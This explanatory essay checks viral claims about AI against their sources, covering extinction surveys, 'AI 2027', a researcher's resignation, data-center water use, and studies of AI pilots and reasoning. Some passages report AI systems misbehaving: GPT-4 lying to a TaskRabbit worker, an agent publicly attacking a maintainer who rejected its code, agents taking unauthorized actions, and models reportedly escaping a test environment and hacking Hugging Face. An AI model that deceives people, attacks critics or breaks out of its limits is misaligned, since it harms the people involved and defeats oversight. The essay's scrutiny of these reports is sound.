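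A company's own report sometimes leaves out the conditions of a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described how the model had hired a worker through TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, to solve a puzzle that screens out bots, and had lied to the worker about having poor eyesight. The historian Yuval Noah Harari repeated this account almost exactly on television. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) checked the transcripts and found that the testers had told the model to hire the worker and had given it an account, a false name and a credit card, though the model came up with the lie about eyesight itself. Quanta later corrected the essay, which had misdescribed how the testers guided the model.

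Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* traces a viral 2026 claim that AI had hacked the National Security Agency to an exercise in which the agency used Anthropic's Mythos model to probe its own networks. It cites an editor at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, who said corrections usually reach fewer people than the original false claim.

### When the evidence catches up

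Some headlines about artificial tests make clear that they were tests. *‘This is AI out of control’*, published by The Bureau of Investigative Journalism in July 2026, described Claude disobeying Anthropic's chief executive, and its headline ended with "in simulations". The summary beneath it said that researchers construct such scenarios deliberately. The headline was as dramatic as most from 2025, but readers who went no further still learned that the events weren't real.

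Some of the warnings also gained better evidence. Sacks said that a year after the study nobody had seen such behavior "in the wild", but there was already at least one disputed case. In February 2026, Schneier relayed a software volunteer's account in *Malicious AI* (2026). The volunteer, who maintained a widely used piece of software, had rejected code submitted by an AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him, apparently to shame him into accepting the code. A commenter pointed out that without the agent's instructions nobody could be sure it had acted on its own. Later in 2026, AI companies disclosed other incidents in which their agents took unauthorized actions on real computer systems.

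These incidents support the general warning behind the blackmail test, that an agent pursuing a task may harm people or break rules when something gets in its way. They are much weaker evidence that models want to survive, since an agent can attack a critic or bypass a restriction just to finish its work. They also don't make the 2025 headlines accurate about that year's test. The claim that AI agents attack people who obstruct them went beyond what an experiment with an invented company had shown. A writer can now cite a real case for that claim, but still has to say how often it happens and who gave the agent its instructions.

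## Widely shared warnings of catastrophe, checked against their sources

Four warnings about AI that reached millions of people show how a claim can change as it spreads. Because all four are famous, they can't show how often that happens. They range from a 2023 statistic to a researcher's resignation in September 2026.

### The statistic about half of AI researchers

In March 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the American nonprofit Center for Humane Technology gave a talk called "The AI Dilemma". The recording drew millions of views on YouTube. Harris and Raskin said on an early slide that half of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10 percent chance that humans will go extinct because they can't control AI.

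The figure came from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, which also ran the larger 2023 survey. AI Impacts wrote to about 4,300 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 responded. Not everyone got the same questions, and fewer than 200 people answered the one behind the slide. It asked for the chance that human inability to control AI would cause extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10 percent, so half of them did say 10 percent or more. But the slide left out disempowerment and presented the result as the view of AI researchers in general.

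Later that month, Harris and Raskin repeated the statistic in a New York Times essay with Yuval Noah Harari. They restored the words about disempowerment but wrongly described the people surveyed as more than 700 "top academics and researchers behind the leading A.I. companies". Anyone with a paper at either conference qualified, including graduate students. The essay also asked readers to imagine boarding a plane when half its engineers say it has a 10 percent chance of crashing. Aircraft engineers could base such a number on tests and crash records, but the AI researchers had no comparable data.

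The choice of question mattered more than any of these changes. Other respondents in 2022 estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or disempowerment in any way, and their median was only 5 percent. That is odd, because losing control of AI is just one of those ways and can't be likelier than all of them together. AI Impacts suggested that this might be noise, since different people had answered each question. But the same pattern appeared in the 2023 survey, which had far more respondents. The share who gave at least 10 percent ranged from 38 to 51 percent, depending on the wording. Small changes in a question can move these answers a lot, so "half" is defensible for one wording but too high for the others.

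A newer survey seems to show the opposite. Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" Only about 3 percent named existential risk, according to Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, which answers its title question with "our survey suggests not".

The survey doesn't support that answer, because respondents named their biggest worry and didn't estimate a probability. Someone who puts extinction at 5 percent may still worry more about criminals using AI this year. The most common answer, malicious use, came from only 10.6 percent of respondents, and 7.1 percent named jobs, so the same reasoning would imply that AI researchers aren't concerned about malicious use or unemployment either. The survey does show that extinction isn't most researchers' biggest worry, which someone who had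 heard only the Harris and Raskin statistic might not guess.

### "AI 2027"

"AI 2027" is a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the blogger Scott Alexander wrote it, among others. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own research. By March 2027 the company has an AI that codes better than the best humans, and by the end of that year it has superintelligence. The story has two endings. In one, the race with China continues, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the United States slows down and a small group of people keeps control.

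Anyone who retells "AI 2027" as a prediction that AI will kill humanity is reporting half of it. The year in the title is also easy to misread. At publication, the authors thought 2027 was roughly the most likely year for the key events, but several of them thought the events would probably come later. Both can be true. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20 percent chance, 2028 15 percent, 2029 12 percent and 2030 10 percent, and spreads the rest over later years, 2027 is the most likely year. But the forecaster still thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the event will come later, and the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50 percent until 2030.

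In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his estimate was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". The next month, a new version of the group's model put the full automation of coding about three years later than before. The Guardian covered the change in January 2026 with a headline about an expert delaying his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". In spring 2026, after several months of rapid progress, the group moved its estimates earlier again, so readers who had heard only about the delay would have thought the group's dates were later than they were.

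The most detailed criticism came from a physicist who writes under the name titotal and who went through the model behind the dates. One version of it assumed that the length of task an AI can handle keeps doubling, and that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes $T$ months, then $n$ doublings take

$$T(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{n-1}) = 10\,T\,(1 - 0.9^{n})$$

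However large $n$ becomes, this never exceeds $10\,T$. If the first doubling took five months, for example, AI would be able to handle tasks of unlimited length after 50 months. The first ten doublings would take about 33 months and make the tasks about a thousand times longer. The next ten would add only 11 months and make them a million times longer than at the start. The result therefore depends mostly on the assumption that doublings speed up, and very little on how capable today's AI is or how hard the target is. Titotal found little evidence for that assumption in the data. The forecasters accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model, though they said that their forecasts had never rested on it alone.

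By late 2026 the scenario looked more accurate than many critics had expected. If AI has moved at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace, as Todd estimates, the superhuman coder due in March 2027 would arrive between about June 2027 and January 2028. This assumes that the ratio stays the same, which is doubtful because the scenario speeds up from then on.

One real incident also came earlier than its nearest counterpart in the story. In the scenario, OpenBrain's safety team realizes in January 2027 that its model might be able to escape and survive on its own. In July 2026, two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a closed testing environment, and OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks the attack shows what to fear, and in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* he expects "more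 cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". The incident fits his forecast at least as well as it fits the scenario, since the agents broke out of a test but did not set out to survive. The scenario's most important predictions are all for 2027 or later, so nobody could check them by December 2026.

### "Something Big Is Happening"

In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs a company that sells an AI writing tool, posted an essay on X that drew tens of millions of views. He compared the moment to February 2020, when few people realized how soon the pandemic would change their lives. He wrote that AI now did the technical work of his own job, and that lawyers, accountants and other office workers would soon have the same experience.

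In the Business Insider article *Gary Marcus calls out viral AI essay as alarmist 'hype'* (2026), Marcus said Shumer had failed to grapple with the limitations of current models and should "work from the facts rather than just trying to cause an alarm".

In a good example from Marcus, Shumer cited METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as finding that a recent model, Claude Opus 4.5, could complete tasks that take a human expert nearly five hours. But METR found that the model succeeds at tasks of that length only half the time. For an 80 percent success rate, the length was only 27 minutes. Shumer's essay left out the second figure, which an employer deciding whether to replace an accountant would want to know.

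Spotify had just said that its best developers hadn't written a line of code since December, and a blog that reposted the Business Insider article added a reply saying this confirmed "exactly what the essay said". Spotify's statement confirms only part of the essay. The essay's most alarming claim was about jobs, and developers who direct an AI and check its output still have jobs.

Shumer's technical forecast was roughly right. He expected AI to work independently for days at a time within a year, and by December 2026 the leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But his essay overstated how reliable AI was when he wrote it. His claims about employment are harder to judge because he repeated Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, and those five years aren't over.

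### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. The announcement was seven posts long, but most people who heard about it heard only a sentence or two.

Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. He predicted that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power. He wrote that "the people building AI" sincerely think it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", and that senior staff express more fear in private than in the press. At Anthropic, he said, people understand the danger but think they must win the race because nobody else will act responsibly. He thought an agreement among American companies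 to slow down was becoming more realistic, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. In the last post, he urged other researchers to speak up.

The first post had 169 million views, 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts by September 13, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 got 6.1 million views, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million views and 5,000 reposts in its first 48 hours.

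By these figures, Sharma's post got one repost for every 200 views and Coxon's about one for every 1,000. The comparison is rough because the counts come from different stages of each post's life, but it suggests that unusually keen reposting doesn't explain the 169 million views of Coxon's post. News coverage, recommendations and replies from well-known people probably brought in a large audience who saw the post but didn't repost it. Lichtenberg's article wrongly presents "over 100 million accounts on X" as a sign that the public is ready for the message. X counts a view each time it displays a post, so one account can supply several, and a view doesn't mean agreement.

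The three messages also differed, though paddo calls them "same genre, same warning". Leike complained that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Sharma warned of "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one, as NE Herald's *'World in peril': Anthropic Safeguards head Mrinank Sharma quits* (2026) reports. Coxon named a specific catastrophe and a date. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks this difference mattered, because "fear sells" and some of the most extreme views of AI risk were the ones that reached the masses. He also thinks the Hugging Face attack and the Navier–Stokes result had already put people on edge. Lichtenberg stresses public anger about data centers, and paddo stresses that Coxon's colleagues backed him up. We can't tell from one viral thread which of them is right.

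### What his colleagues confirmed

Within hours, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his statement that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and his personal estimate of the chance, ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". On September 13, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

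All four still worked for the company that Coxon had criticized, so this is strong evidence that some people building AI hold the belief he described, but it doesn't show how many do. "The people building AI" sounds like nearly everyone, yet Coxon himself wrote that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized" the stakes. According to Lichtenberg, in July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for slowing AI development. That shows widespread concern about the speed of progress, but employees could sign the letter without believing that extinction was likely.

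The colleagues confirmed a belief but offered no new evidence that it was right. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) complains that journalists hear "10%" from the head of alignment science and assume it is an expert measurement. Hubinger knows a great deal about training AI models, but he has no more of a track record of predicting extinction than other forecasters do.

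Coxon's accusation that the companies are irresponsible got less support than his claim about their beliefs. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, objects that he gave no documents or specific examples. She quotes the journalist Ian Krietzberg, who said that Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle on either company because he revealed nothing secret about them. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but worried that it might. He could still think the race itself reckless, but someone who had read only "neither company is acting responsibly" would probably be surprised.

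### Five years, ten years or the end of the century

Coxon gave a deadline but no probability, while Hubinger gave both, with a different deadline. "Within the next decade" runs to September 2036, and "the end of the decade" is about 2030. Retellings often mixed the two warnings.

Three of the versions in the table come from television. Marcus's *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) describes Coxon's interview on CNN, and The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria everyone else loses* (2026) reproduces a post by Fox News. The CBS News wording appears in lamplighter's forum post *Anthropic Researcher says More Than 10% Chance AI 'could Kill All Humans'* (2026). Two more are headlines, Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* and Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*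 (2026). The last is from the news site Huxiu, which published a Chinese translation of an English essay as *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026).

| Version | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon's thread | end of the decade | none ("could") |
| Hubinger's reply | ten years | more than 10% |
| CNN | five years | none ("might") |
| CBS News | ten years | more than 10% that AI "could" |
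| Fox News | end of the decade | none ("could become capable of taking over the world") |
| Novara Media, headline | ten years | none ("could") |
| Maxwell, headline | ten years | 10% |
| paddo, summary | this decade | more than 10% |
| Huxiu, on Coxon | end of this century | none ("could") |

The television versions stayed fairly close to what the two men said. CNN rounded up slightly to "five years", and Fox News reported a warning that AI would take over the world if development didn't slow down, which is milder than a warning that it would kill everyone.

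The most alarming change was in the summary at the top of paddo's article, which combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline. If a 10 percent risk were spread evenly over ten years, only about 4 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030. Hubinger may not think the risk is evenly spread, but his post gives no figure for this decade. Paddo quotes him correctly further down, so the summary left out a detail that the article kept, as headlines about the blackmail test also did.

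Other changes made the warning weaker. Maxwell's headline left out "more than", and Huxiu's translation moved the deadline 70 years later. Forlini's headline gave the right deadline but presented Coxon's report of what staff believe as Coxon's own claim.

Some reports changed who or what a warning was about. The Washington Times (2026) wrote that Coxon had said the technology was "gambling with our lives", when he had accused the companies. TechSpot (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plan for what to do if AI did kill everyone, but Hubinger's remark was about having no plan to align superintelligence.

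Critics also misdescribed the thread. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, says Coxon made clear that he believed software could soon "gain full human-level awareness", and that Hubinger saw a greater than 10 percent chance that software "goes sentient" and kills everyone. Neither man mentioned sentience, so Bode's point that nobody has evidence that software is about to become aware doesn't address what Coxon said. The extinction argument doesn't require sentience, because a system can pursue a goal competently without being aware of anything.

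### Claims about Coxon himself

Coxon wrote that he had spent "the last three years doing pretraining research at both OpenAI and Anthropic". The total is accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean three years at each. Opponents then understated his time at Anthropic. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, says he reportedly worked there for "about six weeks", or at most a few months. Paddo says four months but also repeats a report that he joined in July, which would make it ten weeks at most.

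Axios' *Scoop* (2026), based on an interview with Coxon the day after he resigned, reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months. Public reports are unlikely to settle the matter much better. Employees there must stay six months before they own any of their shares outright, and he left two months short. The dates are consistent and put his arrival in about May 2026, which leaves more than two and a half years for OpenAI, where he still holds shares. Tenbarge published the six-week figure three days after the Axios interview, and on September 15 Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, still gave "anywhere from six weeks to four months". Marcus suspects that an inaccurate AI-generated profile was the source of false claims about Coxon's tenure.

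Opponents also disagreed about Coxon's motives. Elon Musk, who was building a competing AI company, called the thread a "psy-op", according to Huxiu. Tenbarge described apocalyptic warnings as a proven way for the industry to build hype and influence regulation. That explanation fits Coxon poorly, since he gave up his Anthropic shares and suggested a ban that would hurt the companies and presumably lower the value of his OpenAI shares.

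Bass (2026) presented Coxon as the product of an "Anthropic Network" of organizations that profit from fear of AI, and said that METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models, was "on Anthropic's payroll". By Bass's own account, the money comes from a foundation that holds Anthropic shares. That could be a conflict of interest, but it is not payment by Anthropic, and Bass gives no evidence linking Coxon to the funding.

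Goertzel, an AI researcher, makes a better-documented case. He reports that Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology", in 2021, before working on leading AI models. He also reports that Coxon received a $20,159 award in 2022 from a foundation that is a major funder of AI safety work. For the award, Goertzel cites a research group's reading of the foundation's filings, and he calls the exact figure "online gossip". He concludes that Coxon was worried about AI before joining the companies, and that the worry "seems heartfelt".

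If Goertzel is right, people should not treat Coxon's fear of extinction as something he discovered on the job. Coxon would also have been sincere, which contradicts the charge of marketing. Goertzel's account has little bearing on what Coxon said about his colleagues' beliefs, because the colleagues confirmed it themselves.

There is also some evidence of a planned launch. Paddo reports that The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread appeared. Later in September, the news site Pirate Wires cited anonymous sources who said that a public relations firm with AI safety clients had booked Coxon's interviews. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (SmokingJoe, 2026) reproduces that post. Coxon had said he wasn't working with any outside organization, so if the sources are right, he misled people and owed part of his reach to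 professional help. Marcus also mentions an accusation that Coxon was a Democratic operative, but says it came without real evidence.

### Marcus's reply

Marcus wrote about Coxon three times in about two days. In his immediate reaction, *Two dire warnings* (2026), he wrote that Coxon exaggerated what AI would do soon but had given a disconcerting and plausible account of how people at the two companies think. Next, in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026), he called for a public boycott of generative AI, citing Hubinger's post as a reason. He added that he didn't worry much about extinction, because humans are too resilient and live in too many places.

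In his reply of September 10, addressed to the CNN host Anderson Cooper, he defended Coxon against personal attacks but rejected the scenario. He said it was absurd to call Coxon an entry-level employee when he had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. He wrote that some of what Coxon said was true and some was speculation, and that the media too rarely distinguished what Coxon could know from what lay outside his expertise. Coxon could testify to what his colleagues believed because he had heard them talk, but working on pretraining gave him no special knowledge of how an AI might kill everyone on Earth.

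That distinction is more useful than Marcus's headline claim that AI "is not going to kill all humans by 2030". Coxon had written that people building AI believe it *could*. Marcus's argument about resilience is a reason to doubt that anything would kill everyone, but it doesn't address a permanent loss of human control. If humanity survives past 2030, Marcus's prediction will have been correct, but Coxon's statement about what his colleagues believed in 2026 will be no less accurate.

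## Widely shared skeptical claims, checked against their sources

A skeptical claim about AI may be wrong from the start, stretch a sound study beyond what the researchers tested, or go out of date while people keep sharing it. The last problem is hard to avoid because companies may replace the tested models within months.

### The data center in Chile

In *Empire of AI*, a 2025 book about OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao wrote that a data center Google wanted to build in Cerrillos, on the edge of Santiago, could use "more than one thousand times" the water consumed by the area's 88,000 residents. The New York Times, Time and The Economist all recommended the book, and Hao repeated the comparison in an interview.

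The claim was wrong from the start because of a unit error in one of its sources. Google's filing gave a figure of 169 liters of water a second for the data center, or 5.33 billion liters a year. For the residents, Hao relied on a document from the public water agency, which put their 2019 use at 5.1 million liters. The agency had written "liters" where it meant cubic meters, which are 1,000 liters each. The residents had used 5.10 billion liters, so the data center's figure was 1.045 times theirs, not 1,045 times. Hao (2025) explained the error that December and changed the sentence to say that the data center could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos.

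The mistake shows in the arithmetic, since 5.1 million liters shared among 88,000 people over a year is 0.16 liters each per day, less than a glass. The blogger Andy Masley noticed this about six months after the book came out and described it in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* (Masley, 2025). Hao replied under his post that the numbers had seemed strange to her too. Her Chilean collaborator had asked the agency whether it meant cubic meters and got no answer. Local journalists and organizations then vouched for the figures, and Hao printed the claim without the agency's answer.

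Masley also objected that 169 liters a second was the most Google would have been allowed to draw. Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, had permission to draw the same amount and used about 20 percent of it. At that rate, the Chilean center would have used 1.07 billion liters a year, about a fifth of what the residents used. (Masley's own total is 1.77 billion, partly because of a slip in multiplication. His daily figure of 3.8 million liters comes to 1.39 billion a year.)

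Hao kept the maximum. She answered that nobody knows what discount to apply to a building that doesn't exist, and that companies can ask for more water later, as Amazon did when it sought a 48 percent increase at three data centers in Spain. Her "could use" is accurate, but the sentence compares the most a data center might draw with what people actually drew, and few readers will notice. It also leaves out the size of the water system, which served about 650,000 people in Cerrillos and neighboring areas. Even the maximum would have been about 10 percent of the water that system sold.

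Google never drew any of the water. A Chilean court partly reversed the data center's permit in February 2024, according to Reuters' *Chile partially pulls Google data center permit, seeks tougher environmental checks* (2024). PBS's *Google to pause plans for big data center in Chile* reports that the company then promised to restart the process with a different cooling system.

Hao corrected a second claim at the same time. Her book had said that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. The figure came from *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which projected that much *withdrawal*, meaning water taken from rivers, lakes and the ground. Power plants return most of the water they withdraw. In the sentence after that projection, the paper put *consumption*, which is mostly evaporation, at about an eleventh of the total.

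Masley's criticism of this passage also contains a mismatch. He wrote that only about 3 percent of Hao's total would be drinking water, based on a range of 150 to 280 billion liters that he took to be the on-site consumption of AI data centers. In the paper, that range is a forecast for all American data centers in 2028, including those that don't run AI, so it can't be compared with a worldwide figure for AI in 2027.

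### "A bottle of water per email"

The best-known claim about AI's water use is that writing one email with ChatGPT uses a bottle of water. The figure comes from a September 2024 article in The Washington Post. The newspaper worked with Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside, who co-wrote *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*. *Sending One Email With ChatGPT is the Equivalent of Consuming One Bottle* (Crouse, 2024) gives the figure as 519 milliliters for a 100-word email written by GPT-4.

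The Guardian and Forbes repeated the claim about GPT-4's water use, according to Sentient Media. *California wildfires raise alarm on water-guzzling AI like ChatGPT* (Thier, 2025) converted it to 27 liters for a year of weekly emails. The fact-checking site Snopes also repeated it, as did many of the most popular short videos about AI and the environment. As the claim spread, "a 100-word email written by GPT-4" often became "every prompt".

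Crouse wrote that the Post's reporting was based on *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*. But the paper estimated a bottle for every 10 to 50 responses, from the older model GPT-3. Its method is simple:

$$\text{water} = e\,(\rho_{\text{on}} + \theta\,\rho_{\text{off}})$$

- $e$ is the energy the servers use for one response.
- $\rho_{\text{on}}$ is the water that evaporates at the data center for each kilowatt-hour of server energy, on average 0.55 liters at Microsoft's American sites.
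- $\rho_{\text{off}}$ is the water that evaporates in generating each kilowatt-hour of electricity, on average 3.14 liters in the United States.
- $\theta$ adds the electricity the building uses for cooling and other overhead, here 17 percent.

Li and colleagues assumed that a response uses 4 watt-hours. That gives 16.9 milliliters of water, of which 2.2 evaporate at the data center. The Post's figure is about 30 times higher because the Post assumed 140 watt-hours.

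Ren never published how he got from 4 to 140, but Masley's *I might have found the specific way* offers a plausible reconstruction. Ren said on a podcast that he scaled up from smaller models. One of them, Llama-3-70B, has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and GPT-4 was rumored to have 1.8 trillion, about 26 times as many. If Llama needed 5.1 watt-hours for an email, 26 times that would be 133 watt-hours.

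According to the same rumor, however, GPT-4 used only about 280 billion of its parameters at a time, so the multiplier should have been closer to 4. The Llama measurements also came from a laboratory setup, and Microsoft researchers later wrote that estimates of this kind could overstate real energy use by 4 to 20 times. Ren hasn't confirmed the reconstruction, but the 140 watt-hour figure looks doubtful in any case. The servers that ran GPT-4 drew about 10 kilowatts, so at that figure one email would have occupied a whole server for 50 seconds, even though these servers answer many prompts at once.

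### What the companies count

In August 2025 Google published the first detailed measurements by a large AI company of how much energy and water a prompt uses. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported that the median text prompt to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours of energy and 0.26 milliliters of water, or five drops. OpenAI's Sam Altman had given similar figures for ChatGPT, 0.34 watt-hours and 0.3 milliliters, without explaining what they included.

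Google's estimate of about five drops of water per Gemini query covers only the water that evaporates at its data centers. PC Gamer's *They're just hiding the critical information* quotes Ren's complaint that the company was "hiding the critical information", but mistakenly calls him one of the study's authors. The dispute was still going in November 2026. Mukherjee (2026), in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*, reports that researchers consider the real figure "far higher" once it includes the water used by power plants.

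We can estimate how much higher from the American averages in Li and colleagues' paper. The rows of this table differ only in scope and all use the same amount of energy.

| What the figure counts | Water for one Gemini prompt |
|---|---|
| Evaporation at the data center | 0.26 ml |
| Evaporation at the data center and at power plants | about 1 ml |
| All water withdrawn, including water later returned | about 11 ml |

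The choice of what water to count can therefore alone change the answer about fortyfold. It also explains most of the gap in a comparison Google made in its own favor. Elsworth and colleagues set their 0.26 milliliters against an earlier estimate of up to 50 milliliters, about 190 times as much. That 50 is the top of Li and colleagues' range and includes water used by power plants. It comes from Washington State, where a lot of water evaporates from hydroelectric reservoirs. Li and colleagues' American average for the data center alone was 2.2 milliliters, only about 8 times Google's figure.

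Experts disagree about which scope is right. The computing researcher Jonathan Koomey told WIRED that he increasingly thinks the water used by power plants should be left out, because hardly anyone counts it when discussing other industries. Ren's group includes it because the data center's demand for electricity causes the evaporation. Either choice works if both sides of a comparison use it. Google's figure is also limited because the median describes a typical prompt and doesn't reflect how much a few very long ones use. Multiplying it by the number of prompts would understate Google's total.

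The Post's 519-milliliter bottle is about 2,000 times Google's 0.26 milliliters, and the difference in scope explains little of that gap. Including power plants accounts for a factor of about 3.4, and the remaining factor of about 580 comes from the assumed energy use.

Ren now regards the 2024 estimate as outdated because models have become more efficient, according to Knowable Magazine's *How Much of a Problem Is AI's Water Use*. His newer figure for an average chatbot prompt is about 15 milliliters, including roughly 5 at the data center. Goedecke, in *Talking to ChatGPT costs 5ml of water, not 500ml*, argues that the estimate was already wrong in 2024. Google's data suggest that both are partly right. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy for a median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, which implies about 8 watt-hours in May 2024. If GPT-4 was comparable, the Post's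 assumption was about 18 times too high when published, and efficiency gains have since multiplied that error by 33.

Current estimates still vary widely. The French company Mistral reported 45 milliliters of water for a fairly long answer, based on a study of its model's whole life cycle. A United Nations report put a text prompt at about 29 milliliters, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Could Use Water Equal To 1.3 Billion People By 2030*. Neither figure is close to a bottle, but the bottle claim still appeared in the headline of Space Daily's *We tend to think of AI as a software problem* in June 2026.

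### Where water is a real problem

Per-prompt water figures are a poor guide to how data centers affect the towns that host them. Nationally, data centers use little water. Masley, quoted in Willison (2025), calculated that all American data centers, most of which serve the ordinary internet, consumed about 0.2 percent of the country's fresh water in 2023. Industry groups use such comparisons to dismiss the issue, and one wrote that data centers use less water than golf courses.

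But a town has to supply its data center on the hottest day of the year, when evaporative cooling uses the most water. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) describes a Microsoft site in Wisconsin that expected to use 23,000 gallons on an average day but requested 700,000 for a peak day, about 30 times as much. For ordinary customers, the peak is about twice the average. A representative of the water authority in Newton County, Georgia, said "we just don't have the water" when a developer asked for 6 million gallons a day.

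The Georgia case comes from *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study that Ren co-wrote. It estimates that American data centers will need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new water capacity by 2030 if they keep using water as they did in 2024. New York City uses about 1,000 million gallons a day. If the industry cut its water use per unit of energy by 10 percent a year, the range would fall to 227 to 604 million. Data centers evaporate about three quarters of the water they take, compared with 12 percent for other customers, so less flows back downstream.

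The maximum that Masley objected to is a poor guide to how much water a data center will use in a year, but it is the right number for deciding how large a utility's pipes and treatment plants must be.

Location matters as much as the total. Hao's book also said that a fifth of American data centers were already drawing on moderately or highly stressed watersheds before the AI boom. Masley conceded that this "is true" but added that companies tend to choose other cooling methods where water is scarce. As of 2025, when many of the largest sites were still being planned, he hadn't found any place in America where a data center's normal operation had harmed access to water. Fengqi You, who studies energy systems at Cornell, told WIRED that water is not a nationwide crisis in the near term but is "gonna be a big problem" in places that are already short of it.

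### "95 percent of AI pilots fail"

In August 2025 Fortune reported that 95 percent of generative AI pilots at companies were failing, according to MIT. The number spread through the business press within days, and some market reports partly blamed it for a drop in technology shares.

The claim came from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by Project NANDA, an MIT group that develops technology for AI agents. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organizations, surveyed 153 executives at conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. They then estimated how many organizations had reached each stage with two kinds of AI.

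| Stage | Custom tools for a specific task | General chatbots such as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Looked into it | 60% | 80% |
| Ran a pilot | 20% | 50% |
| Put it to successful use | 5% | 40% |

The 95 percent figure includes every organization that had not successfully used a custom tool, even the 80 percent that never piloted one. A quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded, so 75 percent of pilots failed. For general chatbots, 20 percent of pilots failed.

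Fortune took the number from the report, which announced that 95 percent of organizations were getting "zero return". The researchers counted a custom tool as successful if users or executives said it had clearly and lastingly improved productivity or profit. They didn't examine any company's accounts, and they described their figures as only "directionally accurate". A company may have a return it hasn't measured. NANDA also had an interest in the conclusion, since the report blamed the failures on tools that don't learn and recommended the kind of agents that NANDA's technology supports.

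The error was already in the source, as it was with the Chilean water figures. The interviews support a more modest claim, that many companies in early 2025 were struggling to turn custom AI tools into profit. They can't show how companies were doing in late 2026.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of "reasoning models", which write out their working at length before they answer. One viral post claimed Apple had proved that such models don't reason at all. Gary Marcus asked whether the paper was a "knockout blow" for large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.

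The researchers tested the models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could gradually raise. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. On harder ones the reasoning models did better, and beyond a certain difficulty both kinds scored zero. As the puzzles approached that difficulty, the reasoning models began to write less working, although they had room for more. Telling them the correct procedure hardly helped.

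Within days, Alex Lawsen, who worked for a foundation that funds AI safety research, published a rebuttal that listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as his co-author. They argued that the models had run out of space for their answers. The shortest solution with $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 255 for 8 disks and 32,767 for 15. They also pointed out that some versions of another puzzle, about ferrying pairs of people across a river, had no solution, and that Apple had marked the models wrong for not solving them. When they asked models for a short program that would solve the 15-disk puzzle, the models wrote one.

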